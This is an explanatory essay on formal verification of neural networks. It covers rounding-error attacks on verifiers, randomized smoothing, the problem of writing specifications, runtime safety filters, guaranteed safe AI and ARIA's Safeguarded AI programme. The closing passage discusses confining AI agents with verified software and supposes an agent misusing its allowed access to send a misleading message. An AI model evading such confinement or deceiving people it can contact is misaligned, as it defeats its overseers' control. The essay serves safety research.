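Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the machine's operations, and every verifier they tested gave a wrong guarantee for some of them. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the deployed network would still round its results.

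An attacker may not need to alter the network. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) considers both attackers who can choose only the inputs to a fixed network and attackers who can change its weights. It shows that rounding errors can make CROWN give wrong results when the attacker can change the weights. Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding errors in the solver that a verifier relied on. Katz and colleagues had already acknowledged that their checks on rounding did not guarantee soundness. They avoided exact arithmetic because it is usually at least ten times slower.

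Rounding errors in ordinary networks are usually tiny, so a proof that the right answer outscores the others by a wide margin is fairly safe, but a proof of a very narrow margin is not. To guarantee the result, a verifier has to bound the rounding errors of the machine that will run the network. This is easier with fixed-point arithmetic, where each rounding error has a known limit.

The competition also has to account for rounding. Its earlier rules let a counterexample miss the specification by a small tolerance, so one verifier could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as right. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly within the input region. If its output misses the specification by at most 0.0001, the verifier that found it still gets its points, but the organizers no longer penalize a verifier that claimed a proof because of it.

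### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without examining the weights. Instead of running a classifier once, it adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved how far an input can move without changing that answer. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the classifier gives the answer c with probability at least p, where p is more than one half, then the most common answer remains c for every input within the distance

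R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Nobody knows p exactly, so people estimate it by sampling. Suppose the network gives the same answer for all 1,000 noisy copies. By the 3/n rule, p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, and Φ⁻¹(0.997) is about 2.75. If σ is 0.25, R is about 0.69. For an image with 3,072 input numbers, that covers a change of about 3/255 in each.

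The method works for a network of any size, because it only needs to run the network. But the guarantee applies to the majority vote, not the original network. Each answer also takes many runs, and the sampling leaves a small chance that the guarantee is false. More noise increases σ but also makes the image harder to classify, which lowers p.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Someone who understands how a network works may find a much shorter proof. In the small network, x1 has a positive weight in both units, so increasing x1 never reduces y, and y reaches its maximum at x1 = 1. When x1 = 1, neither total can be negative, so y = (1 + x2) + (1 − x2) = 2. This proves the exact bound without splitting any units.

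Interpretability research tries to find such explanations in trained networks. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues used them to prove minimum accuracies for small transformers that had learned to pick the largest of several numbers. Trying every input would also give a proof, but the number of inputs grows quickly, and four numbers from 0 to 63 already give almost 17 million. The researchers found that more understanding led to shorter proofs and a less accurate explanation gave a weaker bound. A major difficulty was the part of the weights that no explanation covered. The proof has to allow for the largest error this part could cause, and these allowances add up.

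### Language models

The results for bound propagation on small vision transformers are discouraging for language models, which are transformers with billions of parameters. The competition's language task only verifies a small classifier that runs on a language model's output. The language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the classifier, which has 128 hidden units, uses them to decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. For each sentence, the task-setters generated rewordings and drew the smallest box containing the resulting points. The verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

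The two best verifiers solved all 1,080 of these tasks, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. Even a proof takes the language model's 30 numbers as given, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box. A counterexample may be a point that doesn't correspond to any sentence. NeuralSAT's developers have begun work on verifying GPT models directly.

Randomized smoothing can handle larger models, but it normally adds a small amount of noise to the input, which is impossible with words. Researchers instead delete, hide or replace words at random, and the guarantee covers a limited number of changed words. This suits a filter that labels requests as harmful or harmless. It is much less suitable for a chatbot's answers, because the method takes a majority vote among matching outputs, and two long answers are rarely identical.

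Proofs based on explanations are the furthest from being usable on large models. The transformers that Gross and colleagues studied had one layer and performed a single simple task whose right answer is easy to state. A similar proof about a language model would need an accurate explanation of far more of its weights and a formal statement of what its answers should be.

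## What specification could a learned system be verified against?

Engineers train a neural network to recognize pedestrians because nobody can write a rule that decides from the pixels whether an image shows one. A verifier can prove a formula about the network's output for every image in some region, but "the network reports a pedestrian exactly when there is one" is not a formula until somebody defines, in terms of pixels, which images show a pedestrian. That definition could be a slow program, or it could be like the specification for sorting, which describes the right output without giving a method for producing it. Nobody has either kind of definition for images of pedestrians.

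### The missing definition

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) describe formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. They ask what the property would be for a network that distinguishes people from other objects on the road. They consider such specifications hard to write, and "perhaps even impossible" if the task involves a version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation.

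The environment is also difficult to model. Seshia and colleagues write that in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list all the variables that matter. Verifiers often handle an unknown environment by allowing more behaviour than can really happen, but in traffic this would produce too many false alarms to be useful. For instance, if the model allows any car to swerve in any direction at any moment, almost no way of driving counts as safe.

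People can still write down some properties that a good network should have. Slides by Seshia list several, including monotonicity, fairness and giving the same output when the input is rotated or shifted. For example, a lender might require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score. Such properties can expose faults, but they are too weak to define the task. A network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image satisfies the rotation property without detecting any pedestrians. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, surveys the available properties and stresses that verification is most meaningful when the specification is good.

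Another idea is to use a second network in place of the missing definition. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls these specification networks. Suppose one network drives a car and another recognizes stop signs. "If the second network detects a stop sign, the first must brake" is then a formula about both networks' weights, which a verifier can try to prove. A proof shows that the two networks are consistent with each other in this respect. If neither network's training images included a stop sign half covered in snow, both may miss one, and the car can drive past it without violating the property. Like the programmer's second description of sorting, the second network is another formal statement of the intent, and it needs separate evidence that it matches that intent.

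### Local robustness as a substitute

Local robustness seems to avoid the need for a definition. A person only has to label one image, and if small changes never alter what an image shows, that label is right for every image within distance ε of it. Researchers have proposed many versions of this idea, and *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found no consensus on what counts as robustness to deliberate attacks.

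Local robustness is too weak a specification because it covers only images close to the labelled ones. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left can change a pixel from 0 to 1, the largest change possible, wherever a black pixel was next to a white one. The shifted photograph looks the same to a person but is far outside the region for ε = 8/255. Rain, dusk or a different camera can also change many pixels by more than that. A network could therefore be proved locally robust on every image in a test set and still misread most of the images that a car records the next day.

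A larger ε covers more images, but if ε is too large, the specification contradicts itself. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so if ε is 0.5, a grey image with every pixel at 0.5 is within ε of every image. To be robust at both a photograph of a pedestrian and a photograph of an empty road, the network would have to label the grey image both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian".

### Small changes that alter the right answer

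The problem starts well below 0.5, because a small change can turn an image of one thing into an image of another. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* using MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. They chose MNIST because it was the only vision task on which anyone had trained networks to be robust to sizeable changes.

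For each of 100 test images, their program slightly rotated and shifted images of other digits, found the one closest to the test image, and used it to alter that image without changing any pixel by more than ε. One of the researchers also altered images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit.

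| Images | Largest change to a pixel | Share that people read as a new digit |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0 | 0% |
| Altered by the program | 0.3 | 21% |
| Altered by hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| Altered by the program | 0.4 | 37% |
| Altered by hand | 0.4 | 88% |

They then tested a network with a proof that, for at least 87% of the test images, it would give the original label after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The network gave the original label for 96% of the 100 images that the program had altered by that much. But it agreed with the people on only 63% of those images, and on only 12% of the ones altered by hand, about as good as guessing among ten digits.

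The proof was correct, but the specification was wrong because it required the network to keep answering "3" after the image had become a 5. This requirement is too strong, since it would reject a network that reads every digit as people do.

Training for robustness also made networks worse on such images. Among the images that people read as a new digit at ε = 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with the people on 51%, and one designed to be robust agreed on 8%. Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal this fault because the images in MNIST are centred, straightened and cleaned, so digits halfway between a 3 and a 5 hardly ever appear.

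These alterations are worst cases found by deliberate search, and most changes of the same size leave a digit readable. The alterations are also much larger than the 8/255 (about 0.03) that researchers commonly use for colour images. But in 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues found signs of the same problem at 8/255. They asked people to label small colour images altered by an attack of that size, and estimated that even human accuracy would level off near 90%, because some images no longer matched their original labels.

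Choosing ε more carefully cannot entirely solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues made two altered versions of a photograph of a goldfinch. In one they replaced the bird with a pineapple, and in the other they added random specks that a viewer would barely notice. Both versions are equally far from the original by the distance measure that randomized smoothing uses, so any ε large enough to include the specks also includes the pineapple.

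A better measure of distance might separate them. Ideally, any two images of the same thing would be closer together than two images of different things. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the recognition task perfectly:

1. Suppose somebody has the measure, and one labelled example of each digit.
2. Take any new image, say of a 3. By assumption, it is closer to the example of a 3 than to the example of any other digit.
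3. Giving each new image the label of the closest example is therefore always right.

So anyone who could write down the ideal measure would already have a perfect classifier.

### Tasks that do have a specification

Some networks do jobs that people can describe exactly. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automatic tool extracted the algorithm from the weights and rewrote it in Python, and the researchers then proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly, not only those in the training data. Tegmark called it a toy example. The proof was possible because everyone agrees what addition is, but for the same reason a programmer could have written the program without training a network.

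The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified are more useful, and they too can be compared with something, because they replace a table of advice. Engineers can run them on every entry and look for differences. But agreeing with the table is a good specification only if the table's advice is good. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues tested such advice against the laws of motion. Under stated assumptions about how both aircraft fly, they worked out the positions and speeds from which an aircraft that follows the advice will avoid the other, and they checked the proof by computer. When they used this theorem to check a version of ACAS X, a related system for large aircraft, they found cases in which its advice was not safe by their definition.

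"The two aircraft never come too close" is easy to formalize because it concerns distances, which have units and obey known equations. Seshia and colleagues recommend looking for such statements about the whole system when nobody can specify the network inside it. For a self-driving car, they suggest requiring that it keep a minimum distance from every object while moving. This requirement doesn't mention pedestrians, pixels or networks.

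But stating the property is much easier than proving it. If the car relies on a network to find the objects, the proof needs an assumption such as "the network reports every object within 50 metres", and proving that assumption would require the specification that is missing. People can run tests to estimate how often the assumption fails, but the result is a statistical claim about the kinds of roads they tested.

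### Filters and output checks

Engineers can avoid some of this difficulty by leaving the network unverified and verifying a simple program that can overrule it. Suppose a network controls the speed of a car that is d metres from a stationary obstacle and approaching it at v metres per second. The brakes can slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs v²/10 metres to stop.

Every half second the network proposes how hard to accelerate or brake. The filter calculates where the car would be half a second later, and allows the proposal only if d would still be at least v²/10. Otherwise it brakes as hard as possible. At 20 metres per second, with the network proposing to gain 2 metres per second every second, the filter decides as follows:

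| Distance now | Distance after half a second | Speed after half a second | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 49.75 m | 21 m/s | 44.1 m | Allow the proposal |
| 45 m | 34.75 m | 21 m/s | 44.1 m | Brake instead |

The condition d ≥ v²/10 is an invariant, as in Hoare's rule for loops. The filter allows a proposal only after checking that the condition will still hold afterwards. If it brakes for t seconds, the speed falls to v − 5t and the distance to d − vt + 2.5t². The distance needed to stop is now (v − 5t)²/10, which equals v²/10 − vt + 2.5t². Both sides of the condition have fallen by the same amount, so it still holds. (If the car stops before t seconds have passed, it stays where it is.) Therefore, if the condition holds at the start, the car never hits the obstacle, whatever the network proposes, and proving this doesn't require examining the network's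 weights.

The proof assumes that the brakes work as well as stated. On ice they might slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second, and stopping from 20 metres per second would then take 200 metres instead of 40. The proof also assumes that the obstacle stays still and that d is right. If d comes from a network that recognizes pedestrians, and the network misses one, the filter will act as if the road were empty. Using a radar that measures the distance to anything solid removes the need to define a pedestrian, but then the car may brake for a drifting plastic box.

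*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme, describes a similar arrangement of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a guarantee that covers all three together. Seshia and colleagues also propose that the system monitor the assumptions behind its proof. For example, a car could detect that its wheels are slipping and slow down or tell the driver that the guarantee no longer holds. They want the assumptions to be quick to check and, where a person shares control, easy to understand, even if this means assuming more than the proof needs.

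A filter like this one guarantees only that the car avoids the obstacle. A car that never moves also meets the specification, so people still have to test whether the network drives well.

Some tasks outside engineering allow each output to be checked. If a network divides one number by another, a short program can check the quotient and remainder against the division specification, and a wrong answer fails the check regardless of how the network produced it. In a larger example, the network produces code with a proof, and the proof assistant's kernel checks the proof.

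The same approach can work for some physical systems. To show that a machine settles down after a disturbance, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the machine is at rest, much as Turing's decreasing quantity shows that a program stops. Finding one by hand may be hopeless for a complicated machine. Ammann wants to train networks to find such functions, since checking one takes far less work than finding it and the network that proposed it needn't be trusted.

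All of this depends on correct answers being easier to check than to produce, as they are for division, proofs and Lyapunov functions. The claim "this image shows a pedestrian" is no easier to check than to produce, because the only known way to check it is to have a person or another network look at the image.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this kind of assurance to much more capable AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced from three components:

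| Component | What it has to supply | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A formal description of every future effect of the system and its surroundings that bears on safety, allowing for more possibilities than can really occur where feasible | Whether the world behaves in one of the ways described |
| Safety specification | A formal statement of which effects are acceptable | Whether the people affected would accept those effects |
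| Verifier | A proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper bound on the probability that it does not | Whether the verifier itself is sound |

The first two rows correspond to Jackson's domain assumptions and requirement, so the question of faithfulness applies to each. The proposal adds probabilities and allows several world models or specifications at once.

A small example shows how a proof can bound a probability. Suppose a controller manages a water tank that overflows at level 100. In the world model, the level rises or falls by 1 each minute with equal probability, and an empty tank stays empty. Let V be the level divided by 100.

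1. V is never negative, and it equals 1 when the tank overflows.
2. A rise and a fall are equally likely, so the average value of V never changes.
3. If the tank overflows with probability p, the average of V must eventually be at least p.
4. So p is no greater than the value of V at the start.

If the level starts at 1, the probability of an overflow is at most 1%. V is the certificate, and the steps require only that its average never rises. Mathematicians call such a quantity a supermartingale, and Ammann lists supermartingale certificates among those the programme aims to use.

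The bound depends on the world model's figure of 50%. If the level really rises 51% of the time, the probability of an overflow is about 4%. One remedy is to prove a bound that holds for a range of models. If the chance of a rise may be anything from 49% to 51%, the verifier can still guarantee an overflow probability of at most about 4%. But someone has to choose the range, and a blocked drain might take the real figure outside it.

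### Objections and replies

Critics object mainly to the world model. They point out that biology and human behaviour have no complete set of rules like those of arithmetic. Even with such rules, a proof about a particular person or city would need accurate data about its present state, which nobody has.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one kind of proposal amounts to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He argues that researchers don't know what all of human DNA does, and that a proof would also have to include quantum chemistry. He favours using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety. He thinks a plan to build verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

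Another objection is that "harm" has no formal definition. A warehouse robot harms people by running into them, which can be specified in terms of positions and speeds. But a chatbot can harm people by giving bad medical advice or encouraging a delusion, and whether it has done so may depend on who is reading and what they do next. Nobody has the model of readers or the definition of harm that a specification for the chatbot would need.

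Proponents reply that a world model does not have to describe the whole world. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people use the system. A controller for a power grid needs a model of generators, lines and demand, but not of the customers' biology. The option of bounding a probability also lets the model include uncertainty without resolving it.

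These replies are convincing for a power grid, but they don't help with an AI system that answers any question from anybody, because its setting has no boundary. If a user asks it to write an email, the effects depend on the person who reads it. A world model that allowed for every possible reaction would give a bound too high to be useful, as with the cars that might swerve at any moment.

Ammann doesn't offer a general definition of harm. One of her example specifications limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what it would be if the system did nothing, but someone still has to decide which outcomes count as harmful. She treats the acceptable level of risk as a choice for the people affected, and the programme includes research on how groups with different preferences could agree on it.

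Proponents also argue that people can audit a formal model. A reader can find the 50% figure in the tank model and dispute it, but cannot find the equivalent assumption in a neural network's weights. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust in the results depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. She wants tools that help people examine these by showing them unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Such tools may find many mistakes, but expert reviewers have overlooked errors in specifications far shorter than a model of a national power grid would be.

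Tegmark goes further, arguing that it should be illegal to build artificial general intelligence without at least a quantitative bound on its safety, just as companies may not sell a drug without one. The comparison fits the proposal only partly, because the bounds for drugs come from trials on patients rather than proofs about a model of the body. Nobody has a good enough model of the body for such proofs.

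### ARIA's programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple started it, and Ammann later succeeded him as director. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

The original plan centred on a "gatekeeper", a framework that would let powerful AI systems act in the world only with a verified guarantee. One group of researchers would develop languages for world models, specifications and certificates, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* listed 22 such projects in June 2026. A non-profit organization would receive £18 million for the machine learning. Nine teams worked on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*.

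ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained why ARIA had cancelled the £18 million award. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the abilities the money was meant to develop. ARIA also cancelled the planned second round of funding for physical applications such as energy networks. Ammann added that an international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely.

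The programme now concentrates on open-source verification tools and cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections between power grids, water systems and air traffic control. HACMS, an American military research programme that ran from 2012 to 2017, is a precedent. Ammann (2026) recalls in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that it produced verified flight-control software, including some for a crewed helicopter, that expert attackers could not break into.

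ARIA justifies the change by citing the speed of AI progress and the growing threat of cyberattacks. The change also moves the programme to a field where specifications are easier to write. A firewall's world model consists mostly of other software and hardware, and "no message from an unapproved sender gets through" is much easier to write as a formula than "the grid harms nobody". Ammann warns that even there, getting specifications right for real systems is still hard.

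By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in total. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and ARIA has a separate group attack each verified system, which can reveal faults in the specification as well as in the code around it. Among its projects on physical systems, ARIA reports progress in most detail for a team working on medicine supply chains. The team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the supply chains, and is now developing products with companies. ARIA does not yet report a finished AI controller with a quantitative guarantee in any physical setting.

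One aim of the new projects is to contain AI agents. A specification for the software that confines an agent can list the files it may read and the computers it may contact, without defining good behaviour for the agent. A proof could then establish that the agent never reaches anything outside the list. The proof would not cover how the agent uses the access it has, such as sending a misleading message to someone it is allowed to contact.
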